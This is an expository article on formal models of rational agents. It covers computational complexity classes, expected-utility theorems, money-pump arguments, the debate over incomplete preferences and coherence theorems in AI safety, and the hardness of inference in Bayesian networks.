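# Formal models of rational goal-directed agents and their computational tractability

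## What the models describe and how computational difficulty is measured

A formal model of a rational agent describes mathematically what the agent observes, believes and wants, and which action follows. Economists and philosophers built such models around probabilities and utilities, logicians around beliefs, desires and intentions, and computer scientists around planning problems, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. None of these has become standard. In their survey chapter *Logico-Computational Aspects of Rationality*, van Benthem, Liu and Smets remark that the study of rational agents still lacks a counterpart to the universal Turing machine, the single abstract computer that can run any program.

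For each model, one can ask which action is rational and, separately, how much computation it takes to find that action. Early artificial intelligence researchers deliberately kept these questions apart. John McCarthy, who proposed a logical definition of rational action in 1958, thought the field should first work out what a program could do in principle and then turn to practice. Russell and Subramanian recount this history in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* and doubt that the field would have taken this approach if proofs of intractability had already existed.

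### Agents, environments and programs

Russell and Subramanian also supply a set of definitions that fits nearly every model of an agent. An agent is a physical entity that one chooses to view in terms of its perceptions and actions; whether it thinks is left open. Time runs in steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the agent receives an observation and performs an action, which may be the null action of doing nothing. An environment consists of

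- a set of states, one of which is the initial state;
- a transition function, which gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action;
- a perceptual filter, which gives the agent's observation from the current state.

A history is the sequence of states or observations that such a run produces. A goal is a condition on states or histories that the agent is to bring about or maintain. The environment here is deterministic, though the definitions extend to stochastic environments.

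The agent function is the mathematical mapping from everything the agent has observed so far to its next action. It can be pictured as a table with a row for every possible sequence of observations. Such a table would be too large to build, since with ten possible observations per step, the sequences of length twenty alone would fill 10²⁰ rows. Engineers instead build an agent program, which is code that runs on a particular machine, takes in the latest observation, updates some internal memory and outputs an action. Every program on a given machine produces exactly one agent function, but most agent functions have no program on that machine that would produce them in time.

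One example is a courier robot in a building with three rooms in a row, A, B and C. A parcel is in A, the robot is in B, and the goal is to get the parcel to C. The robot can move one room left or right, pick the parcel up and put it down. The robot has three possible positions and the parcel has four (the three rooms and the robot's grip), so the environment has twelve states. The shortest way to reach the goal takes five actions: left, pick up, right, right, put down.

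The three traditions describe this errand differently. A utility function assigns a number to each history, for example 100 minus the number of steps until delivery, or zero if the parcel has not arrived after 100 steps. A logic of intentions has formulas for the robot's belief that the parcel is in A, its desire that the parcel be in C, and its commitment to deliver the parcel, which it keeps until it succeeds or has a reason to give up. A planning model lists the initial state, the goal, the conditions each action requires, and the changes each action makes. The planning problem is to find a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal.

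With that utility function, a robot that sets off at once and delivers after five actions scores 95. A robot whose program needs 60 steps to work out the same five actions stands still while it computes, delivers at step 65 and scores 35. Both robots find the right plan, but they have different agent functions, because an agent function covers what the agent does at every step, including the steps it spends thinking. Running the slower robot's program on a faster machine would produce yet another agent function.

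Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one whose agent function has the highest expected utility of all agent functions. This definition does not account for the limits of the machine running the agent. In tournament chess, a program could search every line of play to the end and return the best move in each position, but it would lose on time, since they estimate the search would take perhaps 10⁵⁰ times too long. They say such a program has calculative rationality, meaning that it eventually returns what would have been the rational choice when it began to deliberate. The best chess move is therefore well defined and computable, but not within the time a game allows. They instead propose bounded optimality, which requires the best program for a given machine.

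More recent usage emphasises the goal. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." Foster is referring to systems built on large language models, which receive a goal in ordinary language and work out a course of action while running, whereas older control software followed rules that its developers had fixed in advance. This view is closer to Russell and Subramanian's than it first appears, because Foster grants that such a model is itself a fixed function when it runs. The system therefore still has an agent program and an agent function, though with a far less predictable table.

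### Decision problems, worst cases and reductions

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that measures how much time and memory problems require. It works mostly with decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer for every member of an infinite family of inputs. For the courier, "what is the shortest plan?" becomes "given a map, an initial state, a goal and a number *k*, does some plan of at most *k* actions reach the goal?" On the three-room map the answer is no for *k* = 4 and yes for *k* = 5. This change loses little, because a program that answers the yes-or-no question quickly can find the length of the shortest plan by trying a few values of *k*. Complexity is a property of the whole family of inputs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains. A single map has no meaningful complexity, because a program could store its answer.

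The running time of a program is the largest number of basic steps it takes on any input of length *n*, expressed as a function of *n*. This is a worst-case measure, so a program that is fast on almost every input of a given length can still have a very long running time because it is slow on a few.

A problem is tractable if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with *n*, like *n*² or *n*³. The usual contrast is with exponential growth, like 2ⁿ. For an input of length 60, *n*³ is 216,000 steps, which take a fraction of a millisecond on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. The same machine would take about 36 years to perform 2⁶⁰ steps.

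Length here means the number of symbols in the input, so the length of a number is how many digits it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two old methods. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the number of divisions it needs is roughly proportional to their number of digits. Trial division looks for the factors of a number *x* by testing every smaller number, so it needs about *x* divisions. That is linear in *x* but exponential in its length, and an *x* with only 60 binary digits can exceed the age of the universe in seconds.

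Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a fast (polynomial-time) translation that turns each input of X into an input of Y with the same answer. If X is hard, Y must then be hard too. For example, the travelling salesman problem asks whether, given cities, the distances between them and a budget, some round trip within the budget visits each city exactly once. This can be translated into a problem about the courier by making each city a room, giving the courier a letter for every room, and forbidding it to enter any room twice before it returns to its start. The courier can finish its round within the budget exactly when the salesman can. Any fast method for planning courier rounds would therefore give a fast method for the travelling salesman problem, so if the salesman's problem has no fast method, neither does the courier's.

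A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, which makes it at least as hard as any of them. The textbook example is 3-SAT, which is complete for the class NP. It asks whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition is three terms joined by "or" and each term is a variable or its negation. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow describes 3-SAT as the prototype from which researchers derive the other NP-complete problems.

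### The complexity classes

Five classes and one category outside them all cover most results about rational agents.

| Name | What it contains | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that some program solves in polynomially many steps | Do two given numbers have a common divisor greater than 1? |
| NP | Problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomially many steps | Does a social network contain *k* people who are all friends with one another? The certificate is the list of names. |
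| PSPACE | Problems that some program solves with polynomially much memory, however long it takes | Is a statement such as "for every *x* there is a *y* such that for every *z* …" true, when each variable is either true or false? |
| EXPTIME | Problems that some program solves in at most 2 to the power *p*(*n*) steps, where *p* is a polynomial | Does White have a winning strategy from a given position on an *n* × *n* chessboard? |
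| NEXPTIME | Problems where every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in exponentially many steps; the certificate itself may be exponentially long | Can tiles of given types, with matching edges and a fixed tile in one corner, cover a square floor 2ⁿ tiles wide? |
| Undecidable | Problems that no program answers correctly on every input, whatever its time and memory | Does a given program ever halt? |

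The example problems for NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME and NEXPTIME are all complete for their classes. The friendship example, which theorists call Clique, comes from Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), where Fortnow imagines an employee who has to find 300 mutual friends on Facebook. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every possible group. Clique and tens of thousands of other problems reduce to one another, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

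Undecidability is the oldest of these ideas, and a short argument shows that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose a program H could determine, for any program, whether that program halts when given its own text as input. One could then write a program D that runs H on its input, then loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, so H cannot exist. In 1936, the year of Turing's paper on computing machines, Alonzo Church proved that first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is also undecidable. Van Benthem and colleagues conclude that the more a language can express, the harder it is to decide what follows from what. This trade-off applies to an agent that stores its beliefs as sentences.

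Each class in the table contains the one above it, from P to NEXPTIME. A problem in NP needs only polynomial memory, because a program can try the certificates one after another in the same space. A program with *m* bits of memory has only about 2ᵐ possible configurations, and it loops forever if it repeats one, so any problem in PSPACE can be solved in exponential time.

It is harder to prove that the larger classes contain problems the smaller ones don't. Mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXPTIME by adding a time limit to the argument about halting. A program D simulates any given program on that program's own text for exponentially many steps, then returns the opposite answer. D runs in exponential time. Given a long enough version of its own text, any polynomial-time program would finish within the limit and D would contradict it, so no such program can agree with D on every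 input. Since NEXPTIME contains EXPTIME, P also differs from NEXPTIME. Because P differs from EXPTIME, at least one of the steps from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE and from PSPACE to EXPTIME must add problems, but no one has proved which.

Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, and Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials. But circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary programs, and Fortnow concludes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the technique does not extend to P versus NP. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*,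 put his confidence at 96 per cent after AI systems had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, and then proved the algebraic result.

It is also unknown whether P equals PSPACE, which is more surprising because a program can do so much with polynomial memory and unlimited time. To prove that they differ, one would need to show that some problem can be solved in memory proportional to *n* but not in *n*ᵏ steps for any fixed *k*. For decades, the best lower bounds in general models of computation were around *n* log *n* steps. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, raised this to nearly *n*² for multitape Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer. He showed that such a machine can redo any computation of *t* steps in memory of only about the square root of *t* log *t*. Any problem solvable in *n*^1.9 steps can therefore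 be solved in less than *n* units of memory. Since machines with more memory can solve more problems, some problem solvable in memory *n* must take more than *n*^1.9 steps. Reducing the memory further, to *t* raised to any power above zero, however small, would prove that P and PSPACE differ.

These gaps affect how to interpret a hardness result about agents. A planning problem that is complete for EXPTIME provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. If the problem is instead complete for NP or PSPACE, the same conclusion depends on a conjecture, though nearly everyone in the field accepts it.

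### Explicit and succinct descriptions

Since the classes measure steps against the length of the input, how a task is written down can determine its class. An explicit description of the three-room courier task lists all twelve states and where each action leads from each one, in at most 48 lines. Suppose instead that thirty yes-or-no variables describe the building, such as whether a particular door is open, a light is on, or the parcel is in a given room. These variables have 2³⁰ combinations, or 1,073,741,824 states, which is too many to write out in practice. A succinct description names the thirty variables and gives a rule for each action, such as "the robot can pass door 7 only if door 7 is open", and fits on a page or two.

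A simple search finds the shortest plan in either case. It marks every state the robot can reach in one action, then every state it can reach in two, and so on until it reaches the goal or finds no new states. It handles each state once, so its running time is polynomial in the length of the state list, and the problem in its explicit form is in P. Given the two pages of rules, the same search still goes through up to a billion states. Each further variable adds about a line to the input but doubles the number of possible states, which passes 10¹⁸ at sixty variables. The robot's task and the number of search steps are the same under both descriptions, so planning can be proved easy if the steps are measured against the length of the list, and intractable if they are measured against the length of the rules.

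One slow search does not prove that every method is slow. Showing that a succinctly described problem is as hard as it looks takes a completeness proof. Sometimes, though, the plan itself is too long to write down. For example, suppose a robot has *n* switches, all off. It can turn a switch on only when every lower-numbered switch is on, and doing so turns all the lower ones off. Each action therefore adds one to the binary number that the switches represent. Getting them all on takes seven actions with three switches and more than a billion with thirty.

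## Expected utility as a definition of rational choice

Russell and Subramanian's definition of perfect rationality presupposes a utility function. In their 1944 book on game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason to think that a rational agent must have one, or at least act as if it did. They started with only the agent's preferences between risky options and required these to meet a few conditions. An agent that meets the conditions chooses as if it had assigned a number to every outcome and picked the option with the highest probability-weighted average.

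### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The options are lotteries, which give each of finitely many outcomes a probability. As abramdemski explains in *VNM Theorem*, the prizes in a lottery may themselves be lotteries, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. An outcome, in the sense that Gustafsson (2022) uses in *Money-Pump Arguments*, is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. Let *p*A + (1 − *p*)C stand for the lottery that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. The axioms are:

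- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some mixture of A and C to B, and B to some other mixture of A and C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it prefers *p*A + (1 − *p*)C to *p*B + (1 − *p*)C, for every lottery C and every *p* between 0 and 1.

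According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some function *u* gives each outcome a number such that the agent finds lottery X at least as good as lottery Y if and only if

Σ *p*ₓ(*o*) *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *p*ᵧ(*o*) *u*(*o*),

where *p*ₓ(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* in X, *p*ᵧ(*o*) is its probability in Y, and each sum runs over all outcomes. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, which one can choose freely, as with a temperature scale.

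The utilities are derived from the agent's choices. Suppose the courier's parcel can arrive on time, arrive late or get lost, and the agent prefers these outcomes in that order. We set the utility of "on time" at 1 and of "lost" at 0, then offer the agent a choice between a late parcel for certain and a lottery that delivers the parcel on time with probability *p* and otherwise loses it. The agent takes the lottery at *p* = 0.99 and the late parcel at *p* = 0.01. By continuity and the other axioms, it is indifferent at exactly one value in between. If that value is 0.7, the utility of a late parcel is 0.7.

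By independence, the agent can then replace "late" with its equivalent lottery wherever it occurs. An even chance of "on time" and "late" becomes a lottery with a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 chance of "on time", so the agent prefers it to a lottery with a 0.8 chance of "on time" that otherwise loses the parcel. Every lottery reduces this way to a single probability of the best outcome, and that probability is its expected utility. The theorem does not limit the computation needed to find the best lottery.

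This construction takes its probabilities as given. The textbook chapter *Ramsey and Savage* illustrates the limitation with two bets, one that pays $5 if Duke wins the college basketball final and one that pays $10 if a fair die shows three or more. The die has known probabilities but the final does not, so the theory cannot compare the bets. Leonard Savage removed the limitation in 1954 by deriving the probabilities from preferences as well. His agent chooses between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. An agent that would rather win $100 if door 7 is open than win $100 if a coin lands heads must think an open door more likely than heads. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences, so comparing the door bet with bets on sets of these sequences can determine the agent's probability for an open door to within about a thousandth. Savage proved that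 an agent whose preferences meet his axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility with one particular set of probabilities.

Both theorems show only that the agent chooses as if it maximised expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that the probabilities and utilities in Savage's theorem summarise the agent's choices and need not be its actual beliefs and desires. A different formula might describe its psychology better.

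### From a goal to a utility function

A goal can be expressed as a utility function that assigns 1 to histories that achieve the goal and 0 to all others. An action that achieves the goal with probability *p* then has expected utility *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so an agent that maximises expected utility also maximises its probability of achieving the goal.

Suppose the courier robot is in a larger building and can take a corridor, which gets the parcel delivered in 10 steps with probability 0.9, or a lift, which takes 40 steps and works with probability 0.95. If its utility depends only on whether it delivers the parcel, the robot takes the lift, because the lift is more likely to work. With the earlier utility function of 100 minus the number of steps, and zero for a failure, the corridor has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 = 81 and the lift 0.95 × 60 = 57, so the robot takes the corridor.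 An agent whose utility depends only on whether it reaches its goal will use any amount of time or money to raise its chance of success slightly, unless the goal includes a deadline or a budget.

### Money pumps and cyclic preferences

Gustafsson argues that an agent should obey the axioms because, if it violates them, a series of offers can lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free, even when it knows every offer in advance. Philosophers call such a series a money pump.

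The earliest example of a money pump dates from 1955. A dean offers three contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. A candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is worth more to her than the better title. Starting with A, she pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the same trades can be repeated.

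A candidate who foresees all three offers can avoid the $60 loss. She knows she would accept the last exchange, so taking B would leave her with A and $60 poorer. She prefers C to that, so she stops after one exchange. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, blocked this strategy by changing the order of the offers. The dean now announces that for $20 he will go away and leave her with A. If she refuses, he will offer her B in exchange for A, and if she refuses that too, he will offer her C. She would accept C at the last offer because she prefers it to A. Refusing B would therefore get her C, and since she prefers B to C, she would accept B. Refusing to pay would therefore get her B, and since she prefers A minus $20 to B, she pays $20 to keep A, which she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

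A common objection is that an agent with cyclic preferences could resolve at the start to refuse all offers. Gustafsson replies that when the last offer comes she still prefers C to A, and that it is irrational to choose against one's preference. If her resolution has changed her preferences so that she no longer prefers C to A, then the money pump argument has succeeded, because she has given up the cyclic preferences it was meant to argue against.

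### The Allais and Ellsberg choices

Independence conflicts with what many people actually choose. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described four lotteries like these, in which a drawn ticket determines the prize:

| Lottery | 1% of tickets | 10% of tickets | 89% of tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
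| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, but no utility function is consistent with both preferences. Write *u*(1) for the utility of $1 million, and likewise for the other prizes. Preferring L1 to L2 requires *u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.89*u*(1) + 0.01*u*(0), which simplifies to 0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0). Preferring L4 to L3 requires the reverse inequality. The two pairs differ only in the 89% column, where both lotteries in a pair pay the same, and under independence a shared prize should not affect the choice between them.

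Gustafsson constructs a money pump here too. It exploits someone who holds L4 and who, besides having Allais's preferences, prefers $1 million for certain to a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. A dealer tells her that if her ticket falls among the 11% that could still win, he will offer her $1 million for certain in exchange for it. She knows that she would accept, which turns her L4 into L3. Since she prefers L4 to L3, she pays the dealer a small fee to cancel the offer, although she could have kept L4 for free by declining it. Gustafsson gives a longer version for people who have Allais's preferences without the extra one.

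People who choose this way usually say they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have been sure of a million. One might count the passed-up million as part of the outcome, so that "$0 after passing up a certain million" is worse than plain "$0". The contradiction then disappears, because the $0 in L2 and the $0 in L4 are different outcomes. But if outcomes can be split whenever someone violates an axiom, the axioms rule out very little.

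Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example is a problem for Savage's probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies the reverse, because yellow appears on both sides of the comparison. These people are avoiding bets with unknown odds, and no single set of probabilities can represent both preferences.

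Continuity has the weakest defence of the four axioms. Someone may prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, yet refuse any risk of death, however small, for a second bar. Gustafsson shows only that such a person would pay the same fixed fee to remove a risk of death no matter how tiny. He calls this almost a money pump and grants that the argument is weaker if some differences in preference are infinite.

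### Incomplete preferences

Gustafsson's full arguments for the other three axioms rely on completeness, which is also the axiom with the most critics. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes Robert Aumann, who wrote that "the completeness axiom is perhaps the most questionable" and found it hard to accept even as an ideal.

Whether the completeness axiom is a real constraint depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that if preferring an option just means choosing it, completeness holds automatically, since the agent has to choose something. If a preference is a judgement that one option is better, the agent may have no such judgement, and data about choices can hide its absence. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this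 problem with the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values, because people who compare two alternatives usually have no way to mark them as incomparable.

The usual test for a gap in someone's preferences is to improve one of the options slightly. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of someone who owns a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither after that, she has what decision theorists call a preferential gap.

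This test assumes transitivity. She could instead be indifferent between the album and the egg, and between the album and the egg plus a dollar, while preferring the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. Her preferences would then be complete but not transitive. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) concludes that the example counts against completeness only for someone who already has a reason to prefer transitivity. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, add that such examples need not threaten rational choice, and arguably threaten it only if the preferences are complete.

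*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) models incomplete preferences as those shared by every member of a set of complete rankings. In the owner's case, one utility function might assign the egg far more utility than the album, and another might do the reverse. Both assign more utility to either item with an extra dollar, so she prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg. They rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, so she has no preference between them.

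### Whether gaps can be exploited

Suppose the owner holds the egg. A dealer offers her the album in exchange, and she accepts, having no preference against the trade. He then offers to return the egg for the album plus a dollar, and she has no preference against that trade either. If she accepts, she has paid a dollar to get back her own egg. But nothing compels her to accept either trade, so she may refuse the second and keep the album.

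Gustafsson designed a sequence that does compel her, given one further principle. The dealer makes up to four offers:

1. She can pay $1 to keep the egg and end the dealing.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $2 for the same thing.
3. If she refuses again, she can take the album in exchange for the egg.
4. If she refuses that as well, she chooses between the egg and the album minus a dollar.

At the fourth offer she might choose either the egg or the album minus a dollar. Refusing the album at the third offer could therefore leave her with something worse than the album, and could not lead to anything she prefers to it, so she would take the album. At the second offer, then, she might either pay $2 or refuse and take the album at the third. Refusing to pay $1 at the start could therefore cost her $2 and could not lead to anything better, so she pays $1. She could have kept the egg for free by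 refusing the first three offers and choosing it at the fourth.

Under this precautionary principle, she should avoid a later choice that could turn out worse for her and cannot turn out better. The principle is plausible only if she cannot count on herself to choose well later. She could do so by following Thornley's proposed policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. In the simple case, after giving up the egg, she would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. She never has to act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

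Gustafsson considers a similar rule, that an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to deviate, and accepts that his argument fails if rationality requires this rule. He denies that rationality requires it, because by the last offer the reason for the plan has gone and neither choice goes against the agent's preferences. But Thornley is asking whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, not what rationality requires. An agent programmed to follow Thornley's policy avoids the loss whether or not rationality requires the policy, and to do so it needs only some memory of what it has turned down.

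In his post, Thornley disputes a long-standing argument in AI safety that sufficiently capable agents must maximise expected utility, because "coherence theorems" show that any other agent will choose a strategy worse than one it had available. He examined the theorems usually cited and found none that shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem contains nothing about losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the probability axioms will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they don't constrain preferences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, does concern inferior strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

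Some commenters objected to Thornley's narrow definition of a coherence theorem. Another critic tried to supply the missing step by arguing that whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, and the agent will not object. Someone else replied that an agent that prefers not to lose money has good reason to object. Thornley is right on this point, since the scheme works only on an agent that ignores its earlier trades.

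Petersen (2023) formalised the defence in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans still available to it, keeps the acceptable ones, and picks any of these that none of the others beat at an earlier stage. He proved that an agent with incomplete preferences that follows this rule is never forced or even tempted into a sure loss, even under uncertainty, if its preferences contain no cycles.

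Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that incomplete preferences have another disadvantage. In their example, David and John share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. David assigns utility 3 to anchovy, 2 to pepperoni and 1 to mushroom. John assigns 3 to pepperoni, 2 to mushroom and 1 to anchovy. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. Both can gain from a contract in which John sometimes allows a swap from mushroom to anchovy and David sometimes allows one from anchovy to pepperoni. If the contract makes mushroom 10 percentage points less likely and pepperoni 10 points more likely, leaving the probability of anchovy unchanged, each man gains 0.1 in expected utility. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them.

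They acknowledge that their pair judge each trade without considering later offers, and that both men must expect the same offers. Petersen's agent compares whole plans before it starts, so it would already reject a plan if another were better for everyone. The contract therefore helps largely because the pair don't look ahead.

A different worry is that an agent that avoids losses will come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen found that this does not happen if no new options appear, even when the agent doesn't know which choices lie ahead. Petersen also found that if new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far this can go. A critic commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule merely moves the completion to the moment when the agent picks its plan. The objection has some merit, because if an agent can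 randomise between plans, any plan that no other plan beats on every utility function in the agent's family also maximises some weighted average of those functions. An observer of a single run could therefore describe the agent with one utility function. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but at the outset it could have gone either way.

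### The triviality objection

Even without any gaps, the claim that an agent maximises expected utility excludes nothing if outcomes are whole histories. For any agent function *f*, we can define a utility function *u* that is 1 for every history in which each action is the one *f* prescribes, and 0 for every other history. An agent that follows *f* is then certain to get utility 1, which is the maximum. This works for a robot that spins on the spot forever, and for the candidate who pays the dean $60 for her own contract. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Her purchases are consistent with a sensible utility function for fruit, but equally consistent with one that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases.

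Money pump arguments can be resisted in the same way, by redescribing the outcomes. The candidate could say that "A minus $20, when I could have kept A" is a different outcome from "A minus $20", so her preferences do not form a cycle. Gustafsson concedes that without some limit on such distinctions, any sequence of choices is compatible with the axioms. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and argues that it is irrational to care about a lost opportunity for its own sake. With this limit, the axioms again rule out some choices, but the limit depends on a judgement about what an agent may reasonably want, which a purely formal theory was supposed to avoid.

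Another reply restricts what the utility function can depend on. Suppose it can depend only on where the parcel ends up and how many steps the robot takes, with fewer steps always better. A robot that carries the parcel from A to C one day and back to A the next, when it could have left the parcel in place both times, does not maximise any such function. The first trip implies that it prefers C to A by enough to outweigh the extra steps, and the second implies the opposite. The assumption that fewer steps are better is necessary because, without it, a function that gives every outcome the same value would fit both trips.

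A third reply relies on simplicity. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* observes that utility functions are useful in practice because engineers design them as compact representations of preferences. The utility function "100 minus the number of steps until delivery" takes one line, and it predicts that the courier will go round by another route if someone locks a door. The function that rewards a robot for doing exactly what it does must contain the robot's whole agent function, so it predicts nothing that the program doesn't already give. But a short utility function can also be uninformative. "Utility 1 for always turning left" is short, but so is a program that always turns left, so describing that robot as a utility maximiser saves nothing. The description is informative to the degree that the utility function is simpler than the behaviour it predicts.

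## The difficulty of forming beliefs and making one choice

To maximise expected utility, an agent must work out the probability of each outcome and then find the option with the highest average utility. Both steps can be intractable, even for an agent that makes only one decision.

### Inference in Bayesian networks

An agent that is uncertain about thirty yes-or-no facts could store its beliefs in a table with a probability for each of the 2³⁰ combinations. A Bayesian network is a succinct description of such a table. It has a variable for each fact and arrows between some of the variables, which never form a loop. The parents of a variable are those with arrows pointing to it, and each variable has a small table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete combination is a product with one factor per variable:

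Pr(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = Pr(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × … × Pr(*x*ₙ | parents of *x*ₙ).

If no variable has more than three parents, thirty variables need at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers.

Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others. Suppose a cleaner is in the courier robot's building with probability 0.2, and door 7 is locked with probability 0.9 when she is in and 0.1 when she is out. The robot finds the door locked. The probability that she is in and the door is locked is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that she is out and the door is locked is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Given the locked door, the probability that she is in is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. With thirty variables, the same method can involve adding hundreds of millions of products.

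In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem in NP. The reason, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, is that a network can encode a logical formula. Take the 3-SAT formula "(*x* or *y* or not *z*) and (not *x* or *y* or *z*)". The network has

- a variable without parents for each of *x*, *y* and *z*, which is true with probability ½;
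- a variable for each condition, whose parents are the three variables in it, and which is true with probability 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not;
- a final variable that is true exactly when both conditions hold. (For a longer formula, a chain of "and" variables keeps each table small.)

The two conditions each rule out a different one of the eight assignments, so six satisfy the formula and the final variable is true with probability 6/8. For any formula, this probability is above zero exactly when some assignment satisfies it. A fast program for inference would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

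Multiplying the probability by 2ⁿ also gives the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems of counting certificates, whereas NP consists of problems of deciding whether any exist. Roth showed in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1993; longer version 1996) that exact inference is complete for #P. Roth also proved that counting satisfying assignments is intractable even when every condition has only two terms, although a program can then find one such assignment in linear time. Forming a degree of belief can thus be harder than deducing what must be true, though it still needs only polynomial memory, as the problems in NP do.

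An agent may also want the most probable values of some variables while others remain unknown. This problem is NP^PP-complete, according to Kwisthout (2007). It amounts to an NP search in which checking each candidate requires probabilistic inference.

Rough probabilities would be enough for many decisions, but in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that estimating a probability within a guaranteed error is NP-hard too. The textbook chapter *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* notes that this holds for any error below 0.5. Suppose the agent observes that the final variable in the formula's network is true, and a program estimates the probability of *x* to within 0.49. If *x* is true in every satisfying assignment, the estimate must be above 0.5, and if *x* is false in all of them, it must be below 0.5. So if the program sets *x* to true when the estimate is above 0.5 and to false otherwise,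 a satisfying assignment remains if there was one. The program can then estimate *y* with *x* fixed, and so on. After *n* estimates it has an assignment that satisfies the formula if any does. Random simulation has difficulty too. A program could run the network many times and keep only the runs that match the observation, but if the observation has probability 2⁻⁶⁰, it will practically never find a match. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, by Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, shows that several other commonly used relaxations don't make inference easier.

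The encoding of a formula relies on conditional probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. One important exception is networks without such extremes, for which *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) gives a fast randomised method. Huggins explains that the method requires the highest conditional probability of each value to be at most polynomially many times the lowest. The courier example fails this condition if the key is certain to open the door in some cases and certain not to in others.

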